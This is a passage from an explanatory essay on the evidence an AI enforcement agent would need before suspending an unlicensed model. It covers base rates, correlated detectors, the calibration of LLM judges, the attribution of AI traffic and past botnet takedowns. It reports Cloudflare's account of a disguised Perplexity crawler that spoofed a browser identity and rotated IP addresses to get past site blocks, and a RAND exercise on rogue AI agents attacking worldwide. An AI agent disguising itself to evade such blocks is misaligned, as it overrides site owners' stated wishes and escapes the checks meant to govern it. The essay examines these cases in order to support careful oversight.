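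A single test could also reach 95% precision, but a detector that catches 95% of violators would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 lawful deployment in 20,000, instead of 1 in 20. Improving the sensitivity hardly helps at this base rate. A detector that caught every violator but kept its 5% false-alarm rate would still have a precision of only 2%.

The regulator can also change the starting odds by choosing which deployments to examine. If it looks only at sites that users have complained about, and one in ten of those is a violator, a single positive test gives odds of 19 to 9, a probability of 68%, and a second raises it to almost 98%. The agent must then avoid counting the complaint twice. If users complained because the site displayed no licence number, the missing number has already helped put the site in the examined group, so the agent cannot use it again as evidence.

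The base rate is hard to measure when violations are rare. If the true rate is one in a thousand, a regulator's staff who fully investigate 1,000 randomly chosen deployments have a 37% chance of finding no violators. Even if they find one, the true rate could plausibly be several times higher or lower. After one alarm, the probability of a violation is 1.9% at a base rate of one in a thousand but 16% at one in a hundred, so an agent that guesses the base rate could be far off in its conclusion. The regulator would do better to record the uncertainty and require enough evidence to meet the threshold even at the lowest plausible base rate.

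### When four tests amount to one

The multiplication is valid only if the tests are independent both among lawful deployments and among violators. Within each group, an alarm on one test must not make an alarm on another more likely. Tests that share data or a model usually don't meet this condition.

At the medical site, the agent might search the register by the site's name and then by the operator's name, ask a language model whether the operator appears to be licensed, and ask the model to review the file. If all four tests rely on the same outdated copy of the register, a hospital licensed after that copy was made will fail them all. In the worst case, the four tests wrongly flag exactly the same lawful deployments, so the last three add no evidence. An agent that treated the tests as independent would calculate a 99.2% probability that the deployment was unlawful, when the true probability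 was still 1.9%.

A much smaller overlap in the tests' errors lowers the probability nearly as much. Suppose a shared fault makes all four tests wrong about 1% of lawful deployments, such as those licensed under a parent company's name. For the other 99%, each test has an independent false-alarm rate of 4%. Each test alone still wrongly flags about 5% of lawful deployments, so it looks as accurate as before. But together the four tests flag about 9,990 lawful deployments instead of 6. They also flag about 815 violators, so the probability that a flagged deployment is in violation is about 7.5%.

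Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because those 9,990 deployments fail every time. If a fraction f of lawful deployments fails every test, the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/f, which is 100 here. Reaching a 95% probability from a base rate of one in a thousand requires a ratio of about 19,000, so the shared fault would have to affect fewer than one lawful deployment in 19,000.

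An agent can repeat the same error about one site, and with a language model it is easy to mistake the repetition for corroboration. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) had language models judge which of two answers was better. In one test, they asked the same model ten times and treated the share of matching answers as its confidence. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 47 percentage points with this method, against 39 when the model stated its confidence once. The model often repeated the same wrong answer. A second model from another company is a better check than a second answer from the first, but the two may have learned from much of the same text and may misread the same document in the same way.

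Evidence from a different source is more informative. The hosting company can measure how much memory the medical model occupies, which doesn't depend on how fluent its answers are. A regulator's employee can also phone the hospital, and neither check would repeat an error in the register.

Officials can also check for shared faults by running all the tests on deployments they already know to be lawful. If the tests were independent, all four would give a false alarm on about 6 lawful deployments in a million. In a sample of 1,000, officials should see no such cases, but with the 1% shared fault they would see about ten. The sample has to include hospital groups with parent companies, or the fault will not show up. It is easier to expose a bad combination of tests this way than to certify a good one, because ruling out a fault as rare as one in 19,000 takes a sample in the tens of thousands.

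### Whether a stated 90% means 90%

A modern agent would probably read the register, the site's answers and the operator's letters, and then report that it was "90% confident" of a violation, without explicitly multiplying likelihood ratios. That number is useful only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true, and likewise at every other confidence level.

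Poor calibration leads to wrongful actions. Suppose the agent reports 95% confidence for each of 100 hospital sites but is right about only 75. Because 95% exceeds the 90% threshold, the agent suspends them all. Given the harms already assumed for such sites, the 25 wrongful suspensions do three times as much harm as the 75 correct ones prevent.

In the available measurements, language models' stated confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. Tian and colleagues gave 14 models a benchmark of 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. The models chose an answer from each pair and stated their confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from about 12 percentage points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o was right about half the time, and its gap of 39 points implies an average stated confidence of nearly 90%. Such a judge's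 wrong answers would meet the hospital threshold about as often as its correct ones.

The more accurate models in that test were generally better calibrated too, and all 14 are now more than a year old, so current models may well do better. But progress alone may not solve the problem. *REHEARSE* (2025) notes that overconfidence persists across model sizes and ways of asking the question. Other methods can reduce it. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates confidence from a model's internal activity instead of asking the model. The probes were substantially better calibrated than either stated confidence or repeated answers, and used about a tenth of the computing. A regulator that runs its own agent could use this method because it has access to the agent's internals. Developers can also train a model with penalties for misplaced confidence.

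A correction that works on one kind of case may fail on another. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had 13 models judge whether answers were correct in eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, summaries and computer code. The eight models in the main experiment, all small, gave probabilities with an average Brier score of 0.41. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Giving a probability of 50% every time would score 0.25, better than the models' average.

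Afrin and Shihab then adjusted the stated probabilities. If a judge's 90% claims are right 70% of the time, the adjustment changes 90% to 70%. An adjustment fitted on one task and used on another did harm in 34% of cases. A simpler adjustment fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9%. This kind of adjustment can leave the order of cases unchanged, so an agent may rank sites correctly from least to most suspicious and still give them useless probabilities.

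They also proved that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled cases alone, unless it assumes something about how the new task resembles the old. For example, an agent that moves from medical sites to banks may find the same pattern of missing licences whether most of those banks are violators or are licensed under a parent company's name, and it will report the same confidence in both situations. Someone has to investigate a sample of banks to find out which is true. Checking 16 cases takes little work, but it can't establish that an agent is 99% reliable, because an agent that is right 95% of the time is quite likely to get all 16 right.

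A change in the base rate can ruin calibration even if the detector works as well as before. Suppose a developer tests the agent on a set of deployments, half of which are violators. With a likelihood ratio of 19, an alarm in this test is right 95% of the time, and the agent learns to report 95%. In the field, where one deployment in a thousand is a violator, the same alarm is right 1.9% of the time. To avoid this, the agent could be responsible for reporting the likelihood ratio of its evidence, and the regulator for supplying the base rate in the group being examined.

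Calibration alone doesn't make an agent useful. If 0.1% of deployments are violations, an agent that assigns every deployment a 0.1% probability of being one is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish violations from legitimate deployments. A regulator therefore also needs the agent's false-alarm and miss rates.

Published false-alarm rates for monitors in real use are rarer than accuracy figures, but some are far below 5%. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that classifiers designed to block dangerous requests to one of its models increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. If all those extra refusals were mistakes, an agent with the same false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 3,800 of the 999,000 lawful deployments, compared with 49,950 at a 5% rate. Even if it also caught all 1,000 violators, about four alarms in five would be wrong. Such alarms are reliable enough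 for deciding which sites to investigate, but a single alarm is far too weak to justify suspending a site.

### Whether a high base rate can be enough

A very high base rate creates a different puzzle from the low ones discussed so far. Suppose the regulator has investigated a cheap hosting company and found that 98% of the large models there are unlicensed. If the agent then finds the medical site on that company's servers and knows nothing else about it, the probability of a violation is 98%. That is well above the hospital threshold, so under the formula the agent should act, even though its only evidence about this operator is where it rents a server.

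Legal philosophers have argued about cases like this for decades. L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 example involves 1,000 people watching a rodeo. Only 499 of them paid and nobody issued tickets, so each spectator has a 50.1% probability of having sneaked in. On a preponderance standard, the organisers could apparently win a suit against every spectator, including the 499 who paid, but few people think they should. In a similar real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver sued a bus company after a bus forced her off the road at night. Her main evidence against the company was that it was the only one licensed to run a bus route on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that favourable odds of this kind were not enough.

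One explanation is that the evidence has no connection to what the particular person did. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that individual evidence must be causally linked to the fact it is meant to prove, as a witness's memory of a blue bus is linked to the bus. The statistic about the hosting company would be the same whether or not this operator had a licence. A search of the register is different because a licensed operator would probably have appeared in it.

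David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that this difference matters because of incentives. If the agent suspends every large model at the hosting company, an operator there gains nothing by getting a licence, because it will lose its service either way. The two lawful operators in every hundred could protect themselves only by moving to a more expensive host, and the regulator would be punishing them for their neighbours' conduct.

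Choosing the comparison group is also difficult. The medical site may belong to a second group, sites run by hospitals, of which perhaps 1% are unlicensed. The agent could use only the hospital sites at this host, but there may be just three, too few to give a reliable rate. If the agent could pick any group, it could make almost any site look guilty or innocent.

Still, evidence should not be rejected just because it is statistical. Courts rely on DNA matches, whose strength is expressed as a probability, and every detector in this section has an error rate. A DNA match does depend on the individual, since an innocent person would almost certainly not have matched. But witnesses are fallible too, and a court that accepts a witness who is right 80% of the time while rejecting a statistic that is right 98% of the time will make more mistakes. If an unlicensed model at that host is likely to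 give parents dangerous dosing advice, an official who insists on individual evidence has to justify the harm that the delay does to families.

An enforcement agent can usually avoid the conflict because individual evidence is so easy to gather. At odds of 49 to 1, the agent can spend a few minutes searching the register under the names of related companies. If it finds a valid licence, it avoids suspending a lawful service. If it finds nothing, and that result is five times as likely for an unlicensed operator as for a licensed one, the odds rise to 245 to 1, and the regulator can tell the operator what the agent searched for and failed to find. A sensible rule would therefore require both a probability above the threshold and some evidence about the target itself that would probably have come out differently if the target were lawful. The probability would still have to take the base rate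 into account, since ignoring it produces the 49,950 false alarms.

The rule needs an exception for when even a few minutes' delay would be too dangerous, or when a site blocks every attempt to examine it. Officials could then order a short suspension of all large models at the host without accusing any particular operator of a violation, much as aviation authorities sometimes ground every aircraft of one type after a crash. An operator that produces a valid licence could go back online.

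## Proving which system did it, who runs it and whether it was allowed

"This site is running an unlicensed model" sounds like a single claim, but it is true only if five separate findings are true:

1. The act occurred: someone is offering the public a model above the size limit.
2. This system did it: the model runs on the server that the agent has identified, and the site does not pass its questions to a model elsewhere.
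3. This operator runs it: the hospital group controls that server, rather than a former contractor or an intruder.
4. The rule applies: the licensing law covers this kind of service in this country.
5. Nothing permitted it: no licence, test exemption or delegated authority covered the model at the time. A licensed developer delegates authority if, for example, it lets a customer run a model under the developer's own licence.

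If any one of these findings is false, the whole claim is false, so the agent cannot be more confident in the claim than in its weakest finding. Suppose it is 97% sure that the act happened, 90% sure which system did it, 95% sure who operates that system, 98% sure that the rule applies and 80% sure that nothing permitted the system to act as it did. Its confidence in the whole claim is then at most 80%. If the findings are independent, multiplying the five figures gives about 65%. In the worst case, the possible errors never coincide, so the doubts add up to 40 points, leaving 60%.

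In practice, these errors often occur together. An agent that has identified the wrong operator will search the register under the wrong name and so miss the licence too. It can allow for this by estimating the probability of each finding given that the earlier ones are true, then multiplying the probabilities.

The breakdown also shows where more work would help. Being certain of the act would raise the product only from 65% to 67%. If a call to the licensing office raised the last finding from 80% to 99%, the product would rise to about 80%, still short of the 90% threshold for suspending a hospital's dose checker. To reach 90% on five independent findings together, the agent must be about 98% sure of each. The regulator should require a figure for each finding, because a single overall number doesn't show which findings are weak.

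American civil courts do not usually multiply the probabilities of a claim's elements. Juries typically decide each element separately on a preponderance of the evidence, so two independent elements at 60% each would both pass, although the chance that both are true is only 36%. L. Jonathan Cohen, who devised the rodeo example, also raised this problem. The practice may be justified in court, but the agent should not copy it, because the harm from a wrongful suspension depends on whether the whole claim is true.

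### What a record has to contain

The agent will rely on records, such as server logs and account histories, for most of these findings. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for whether a record can be used to settle a finding. The criterion applies to yes-or-no questions about particular events and how they relate, but not to judgments about a system's general behaviour, such as whether it is fair. A record is sufficient if some procedure can work out the correct answer from its contents in every case the question covers.

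Janssen argues that a record can answer a legal question only if it labels events with the categories the legal rule uses, such as "protected data". The record must also show the relation that decides the question, such as where a piece of information came from or whether a permission was valid when it was used. Janssen applies this criterion to whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a human could have intervened, whether information crossed a barrier inside a company, and whether delegated authority was valid when someone used it.

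The medical site illustrates the question about delegated authority. Suppose a licensed developer let the hospital group run its model under the developer's licence, for adult patients only. The server's log shows that the model answered a dosing question at 14:05 on Tuesday and that the software permitted it. The developer might have withdrawn its permission at noon without the server having received the change, or the permission might still have stood. The log would be identical in both cases, so any procedure that uses only the log would give the same answer in both and be wrong in one of them.

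To establish whether an action was allowed, the record also needs to show when permission was granted, what it covered, whether it was withdrawn, and how these details relate to the time of use. If permission was withdrawn at noon, an answer given at 14:05 was unauthorised. The record also needs to label patients as adults or children. If the permission was still in force but covered only adults, an answer about a child fell outside it, and nobody could tell that from a record without those labels.

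The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. A record with both features may still be incomplete or falsely labelled. Janssen also distinguishes whether a record is intact from whether it contains the information needed to answer a question. For example, a tamper-evident log can show that nobody altered it afterward without showing whether the hospital had permission. The criterion also does not help with information that no record captures, such as what an employee reads on one screen and types into another.

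Janssen plans to test the criterion by giving three panels of experts the same cases. One panel would see a bare log, the second the log plus a map of where information came from, and the third a record with both labels and relations. If the panel with the bare log did as well on the relational questions as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. The July 2026 version reports no results. The basic argument hardly needs an experiment, since nobody can read a fact from a record that does not contain it, but the experiment would show whether the missing information matters in practice or whether experts can usually supply it from what they already know.

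An agent that works with probabilities can also draw an inference from a bare log. If developers almost never withdraw permissions of this kind, the hospital was probably authorised at 14:05. But that conclusion rests only on a base rate, like the one about the cheap hosting company. Janssen accepts that a record without the two features can raise a suspicion, which is enough for the agent to keep investigating.

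Operators hold most of these records, and there may be no law requiring them to be kept in a useful form. Janssen reads the European Union's AI Act as requiring high-risk systems to log events automatically but not, on its face, to label those events by legal category or connect them. A hospital could therefore keep every log the law requires and still be unable to prove its innocence. A regulator that wants to use an enforcement agent would do better to specify the records in advance.

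### How the wrong system gets the blame

A user's requests often pass through several companies before reaching a model. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), an AI agent may reach its model through an aggregator, which resells hundreds of models from a single address, or through a relay, which offers another company's model under an unrelated domain name. The user can often switch routes by changing one setting. An enforcement agent that traces the medical site's traffic to an aggregator has learned little about which model answers the questions. Blocking the aggregator's address would also cut off all its other customers.

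Account records can similarly mislead investigators about who was responsible. Ten nurses may share one login, so the account history shows what the clinic did but not which nurse did it. If a thief uses a hospital's access key to run an unlicensed model, every log entry will correctly name the hospital's account, even though the hospital did nothing wrong. Closing the account stops the thief but also cuts off the hospital's own access.

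Imitation can be deliberate or accidental. A program requesting a web page gives its name in a short text called a user-agent string, where the sender can write anything. TollBit (2025), which helps publishers charge for AI access to their sites, describes services that rent cloud browsers to AI developers. To a publisher, these browsers look like ordinary human visitors. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) adds that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser appears to fetch pages through the user's own computer, so its requests come from a home internet address. A model trained on another model's answers may, by accident, give that model's name when asked what it is.

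Research and test deployments can look exactly like violations because they are designed to reproduce them. A university might run an unlicensed copy of a medical model on an isolated network to find out how often it recommends dangerous doses. Microsoft's 2013 operation against the Citadel botnets swept up servers that researchers were using to study them. The AI Kill Switch Act includes an exemption for testing. The agent usually cannot identify a test from the system's behaviour alone, so it has to establish who is running the system and under what permission.

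All these errors can happen when everyone is honest, but someone may also try to mislead the agent by writing material for it to inspect.

### Cloudflare's case against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare and the AI search company Perplexity argued publicly about a case of this kind. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they blocked both of its declared crawlers by name.

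Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test on newly bought domains that no search engine had indexed. Cloudflare barred all automated access in each domain's robots.txt file, the standard way to tell crawlers what they may fetch, and also blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When its staff asked Perplexity about the domains, the answers still contained detailed information from the pages. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked the declared crawler, a second one took over, presenting itself as Chrome on a Mac and changing its IP address to get around blocks. By Cloudflare's count, the declared crawler made 20 to 25 million requests a day and the disguised one 3 to 6 million. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped crawling.

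Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for someone else's traffic. Its statement, quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If that is right, at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare attributed to a disguised Perplexity crawler came from Perplexity. The company also argued that its software visits pages to answer a user's question, which it said was different from crawling. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* quotes Perplexity's complaint that Cloudflare's systems could not tell AI assistants from real threats.

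The two companies were partly arguing about different findings. The test domains are strong evidence that Perplexity's service fetched pages whose owner had barred it, because the details in its answers had no other obvious source. Perplexity's point about users concerns whether the rule applies, not whether the pages were fetched. Perplexity has an arguable case there, since asking an assistant to read one page is different from copying millions, as a company might. But the customers who complained had blocked Perplexity's crawlers by name, so their wishes were clear whatever the visits were called.

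The evidence about the volume of traffic is much weaker. Cloudflare identified the disguised crawler across tens of thousands of domains by a fingerprint, a traffic pattern it found using machine learning and network signals. Its post gives no error rate for the fingerprint. If many BrowserBase customers produce the same pattern, Cloudflare could have been right about its own test domains and wrong about most of the millions of other requests. BrowserBase's records of which customer sent each request would largely settle this. Cloudflare and Perplexity also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots and Perplexity needs access to websites.

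Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the disguised traffic's fingerprint to its blocking rules. To block a visitor from a site that bars every bot, Cloudflare only had to show that the visitor was a bot, and it reported that its system had scored all the disguised traffic as automated. But to remove Perplexity from the list and accuse it in public, Cloudflare had to show that Perplexity was responsible for that traffic.

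### When nobody knows who is attacking

Misattribution can do far more damage when governments are involved. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants played the US president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

The responses participants favoured depended heavily on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China wanted something very different from those who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI, and because the responses were incompatible, the government could not carry out all of them while it investigated. Participants therefore stressed the need to attribute an attack quickly. Many thought the United States currently lacked the means to respond to such an attack, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI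 was behind it and had spread as widely as in the scenario.

The exercise shows what people in that position would want to know, but it does not measure how often investigators would be right or how long they would take. It also suggests that identifying the operator can matter more than identifying the system. An enforcement agent might correctly identify a server in Shanghai as a source of the attack without knowing whether the Chinese government was using it or a rogue AI had broken into a Chinese company. Disabling the server would stop the same traffic in either case, but in one of them it might look like an attack on China.

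A rogue AI also complicates the findings because it may have no operator in the usual sense. The server's owner may not know the AI is running there, and the AI's developer may have lost control of it. The agent would then have nobody to ask whether the AI had permission, and should report the operator as unknown instead of naming whoever pays for the server.

### What identifiers, signatures and detectors add

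Several technologies could make attribution easier. The simplest is an identifier, a unique name or number that an operator registers for each AI agent. If the medical site's model carried one, the regulator's agent could use it to look up the operator instead of guessing. But anyone can copy an identifier, so it is only useful with proof that it belongs to the system presenting it.

Signed requests provide evidence of who sent them. The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. Cloudflare noted in a post that ChatGPT's agent was already signing its requests under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. A valid signature shows that someone with OpenAI's key sent the request and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. It doesn't show that the sender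 was authorized to use the key, so requests signed with a stolen key would also pass.

A signature also cannot show who sent unsigned traffic. It prevents other companies from passing off their traffic as OpenAI's, but it would not have settled Perplexity's dispute with Cloudflare. Even if Perplexity had signed its ordinary traffic, the unsigned requests through BrowserBase could have come from Perplexity or anyone else. A missing signature becomes good evidence against an operator only once nearly all lawful traffic is signed.

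Even perfect identification leaves the legal questions open. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the right to give it. For example, a receptionist with a valid password might connect a hospital's records to an AI agent that the hospital's board had forbidden, and every technical check would pass.

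Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that ties each AI system to a legally responsible person, together with legal instruments that software can evaluate as the system acts. This would supply much of the information that Janssen's criterion requires. It would help most with operators who register, though, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits. An operator who avoids a licence would probably avoid the registry too. The registry could still narrow the search if most lawful operators joined, provided the agent did not treat every unregistered operator as a violator.

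Endpoint detectors look for AI agents from inside the computers where the agents run. Canale and Soulis built one for companies that want to find agents their employees have installed without approval. They argue that behaviour alone cannot identify an agent, because every agent can have a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that does not use AI. A script that contacts a remote server and then runs commands looks the same whether a language model or an ordinary database chose the commands. Their detector therefore also checks which service the program contacts, using a catalogue of 184 addresses for AI services and 39 known tools.

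Canale and Soulis tested the new detector on one Windows computer with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, repeating the test five times. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every behavioural twin. The new detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the runs. As they acknowledge, such a small test gives little evidence about error rates in a real company. But the two rules failed because of what they measured, so no amount of extra behavioural data of the same kind would have separated the twins.

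The detector fails mostly because of timing and hidden routes. Many services share the same delivery network, so the detector can link a connection to an AI company only while the computer keeps a record of the name it looked up. That record lasts one to five minutes. About one scan in three caught an agent that ran intermittently. If scans were hourly and independent, such an agent would escape detection for a whole eight-hour day about 4% of the time. The detector also misses agents that run very briefly or use an undeclared relay.

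When the detector finds an agent, it shows the user a notice but does not block anything. This is sensible, because the presence of an agent does not show that the employee lacked permission. The larger obstacle for the regulator's agent is access, since only the hospital or the hosting company could install such a detector.

### When the agent's findings reach a court

If the hospital group sues over a suspension, the regulator may want to use the agent's findings as evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert witness's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers any AI that the expert relied on, but it does not clearly cover AI output that a party presents without an expert, for example through an employee who ran the program but does not know how it works.

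Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The original version applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Comments closed in February 2026, and in May the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now, as its chair explains in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some said the problem had not yet arisen, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said it was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

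The committee's revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof. Commentators had suggested unbiased validation tests as one alternative. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

The agent estimated the size of the medical site's model from its answers. Under this draft, that estimate is the kind of opinion an expert would give, so the regulator would normally need someone to explain the method. The agent's search of the register, which found nothing, is closer to a plain fact, and a clerk could repeat the search and testify about it. A judge admits evidence of this kind if it is more likely than not to be reliable, so an admitted finding could still be wrong. The court then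 decides how much weight the finding deserves.

As of early December 2026, proposed FRE 707 is not in force, and it may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* that the committee planned to study a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. The committee also scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario has gone further with its own rules for civil cases, which cover AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text was due in November.

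The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposes another solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He would extend the rule against hearsay to statements by AI. That rule generally bars a witness from repeating what another person said outside court as proof that it was true. Under Bellin's proposal, an inspector could not simply testify that the agent had concluded the site was unlicensed. Some AI statements would still be admissible, because the hearsay rule has many exceptions. The committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

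That objection is weaker for an enforcement agent if the regulator keeps the exact version it used, its copy of the register and everything else the agent read. The hospital's expert could run the agent again on the same file, then add the parent company's licence and see whether the conclusion changes. The expert could also ask the agent to explain its conclusion, but the explanation would deserve less weight than the reruns, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it produced the answer.

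## What malware takedowns and botnet seizures proved before acting

Police forces, companies and vigilantes have interfered with malware on other people's computers for more than twenty years, so they have already faced many of the decisions that an enforcement agent would face. When their operations went badly, they were mostly right about the malware but misjudged how much else their methods would affect.

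### Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains

No-IP, a company in Reno, Nevada, gives home computers and other devices a fixed internet name, such as example.no-ip.org, that stays the same when their numeric addresses change. Customers use these hostnames to reach their security cameras, game servers and office computers from elsewhere. In 2014 Microsoft wanted to cut off two families of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, whose operators relied on No-IP hostnames to communicate with infected Windows computers.

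Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can issue before hearing the other side. It applied on June 19 and obtained the order on June 26, according to Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that Microsoft had listed about 18,400 malicious hostnames. The order gave Microsoft control of the hostnames' 23 parent domains, which carried essentially all of No-IP's free service. Microsoft was supposed to route every query for those domains through its own servers, block the listed hostnames and let the rest through. No-IP's chief executive learned of the case on the morning of June 30, when someone served him with the order at his family home.

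The filtering failed that day. According to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), Microsoft had misconfigured its servers, which could not answer the billions of queries that No-IP handled daily, so lawful hostnames went offline along with the malicious ones. No-IP first counted about four million hostnames offline, which The Register's *Sorry, chaps! We didn't mean to steamroller legit No-IP users* reported as four million customers. No-IP later counted nearly five million hostnames belonging to 1.8 million customers. In the settlement announcement, Microsoft acknowledged only that a technical error had affected "a number of" customers.

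The companies also disagreed about when service returned. Microsoft said everything was working by 6 a.m. Pacific time on July 1, but No-IP said it was not. Microsoft gave back 22 of the domains on July 2 and the last one on July 3. Lemos (2014), in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*, reported that all users should have had access again on July 4. So for many customers the outage lasted between two and four days. No-IP (2014) described a customer who could no longer check on his ageing father by camera, and a student whose newly published app stopped working and got bad reviews.

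EFF, a digital rights group, called the order 99.6% overbroad because the listed hostnames made up less than 0.4% of those that stopped working. No-IP found only a little over 2,000 of the listed hostnames still active. By that count, Microsoft cut off about 2,500 lawful hostnames for each malicious one still in use. A more accurate list would hardly have helped, since Microsoft would have sent the same traffic through the same overloaded servers. If Microsoft had first taken over a single domain for an hour as a test, it would probably have seen the queries fail.

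The operation also did a lot of good. Microsoft said it had freed at least 4.7 million infected computers from the criminals' control, according to iTnews' *Microsoft*. An expert at the security company Kaspersky Lab said the seizure had disrupted at least a quarter of the advanced hacking groups it was tracking. These benefits might outweigh a few days' outage if the only alternative had been to do nothing, which is the comparison behind the threshold formula. But Microsoft could instead have asked No-IP to remove the hostnames.

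Microsoft told the court that No-IP had consistently failed to deal with abuse. No-IP answered that its abuse team responded to requests within 24 hours and that Microsoft had never contacted it. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, told Krebs on Security that No-IP had always been very responsive. In its settlement statement, Microsoft credited No-IP with "immediate corrective action" once No-IP had seen the evidence, which supports the company's claim that it was responsive.

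No-IP had also become a defendant. The order, quoted in Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling*, found that Microsoft would probably prove that No-IP had broken the law, partly by negligently enabling the criminals. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft said it was confident that No-IP had not been knowingly involved. Both statements could be true, because negligence does not require knowledge. But Brian Honan, the head of Ireland's computer security response team, complained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Error Plunged No-IP Punters Into Darkness* that nobody had defined the standard for responding to abuse that No-IP had supposedly failed to meet. An enforcement agent could similarly wrong a hosting company by accusing it of acting too slowly on complaints when no rule set a deadline.

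### Citadel and the researchers' servers

A year before the No-IP case, Microsoft, the FBI and a group of financial companies acted against Citadel, malware that stole online banking details. Microsoft sinkholed more than 4,000 domains, redirecting infected computers from the criminals' servers to its own. According to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Angers Security Researchers With Boisterous Botnet Bust*, a Swiss researcher then reported that security researchers had already sinkholed nearly 1,000 of those domains, more than 300 of which were the Swiss researcher's own.

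Computerworld New Zealand's *Oops. Microsoft takes down some researchers' servers along with Citadel botnet sites* explains that these sinkholes had recorded which computers were infected so that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, could notify the owners. After the seizure, Shadowserver no longer received reports from the domains Microsoft had taken.

Infected computers contact a researcher's sinkhole in the same way as a criminal's server, so investigators cannot tell the two apart from the traffic alone. Microsoft correctly identified domains that Citadel used, but about a quarter of those it seized belonged to people who were fighting Citadel. A Swiss researcher had set up a registry of sinkholed domains to prevent this, and Microsoft took the domains anyway. An enforcement agent would make the equivalent mistake if it found a model's answers convincing and therefore didn't check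 the register of licences.

Some lawful activity will not appear in any public register. After Microsoft seized domains used by the Zeus botnet in 2012, the Dutch security firm Fox-IT complained that the seizure had hampered and even compromised several large international investigations (Krebs on Security, 2012). The Honeynet Project, a research group, drew up questions for anyone planning a takedown, including whether it would jeopardise a police investigation. Dark Reading's *Controversy Erupts Over Microsoft's Recent Takedown Of A Zeus Botnet* lists several of them. An enforcement agent would need a confidential way to ask the police whether disabling a model would jeopardise an investigation, because they might be secretly watching that model.

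Microsoft redirected Citadel's traffic and also sent new settings to the infected computers. It said that the settings only unblocked antivirus websites that Citadel had blocked, and that a federal court in North Carolina had approved the change. The settings also reached computers outside the United States, where the court's approval might have no legal force. Claudio Guarnieri, a member of Shadowserver, thought Microsoft should have notified the owners and left their machines alone. He warned of "unmanageable chaos" if everyone did the same as Microsoft.

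The benefits are harder to measure than the mistakes. Microsoft's *Initial revelations and results of the Citadel botnet operation* (2013) estimates that the operation freed at least 2 million computers. Nearly 1.3 million internet addresses contacted Microsoft's sinkhole in one week, but the count rose to 1.9 million when Microsoft also distinguished between the programs making contact. The Swiss researcher thought the operation had made little difference to Citadel. CircleID (2014) suggests that the general public complained so little about the operation because only the botnets used the seized domains, so no bystanders lost anything except researchers and possibly police.

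### Two programs that appointed themselves

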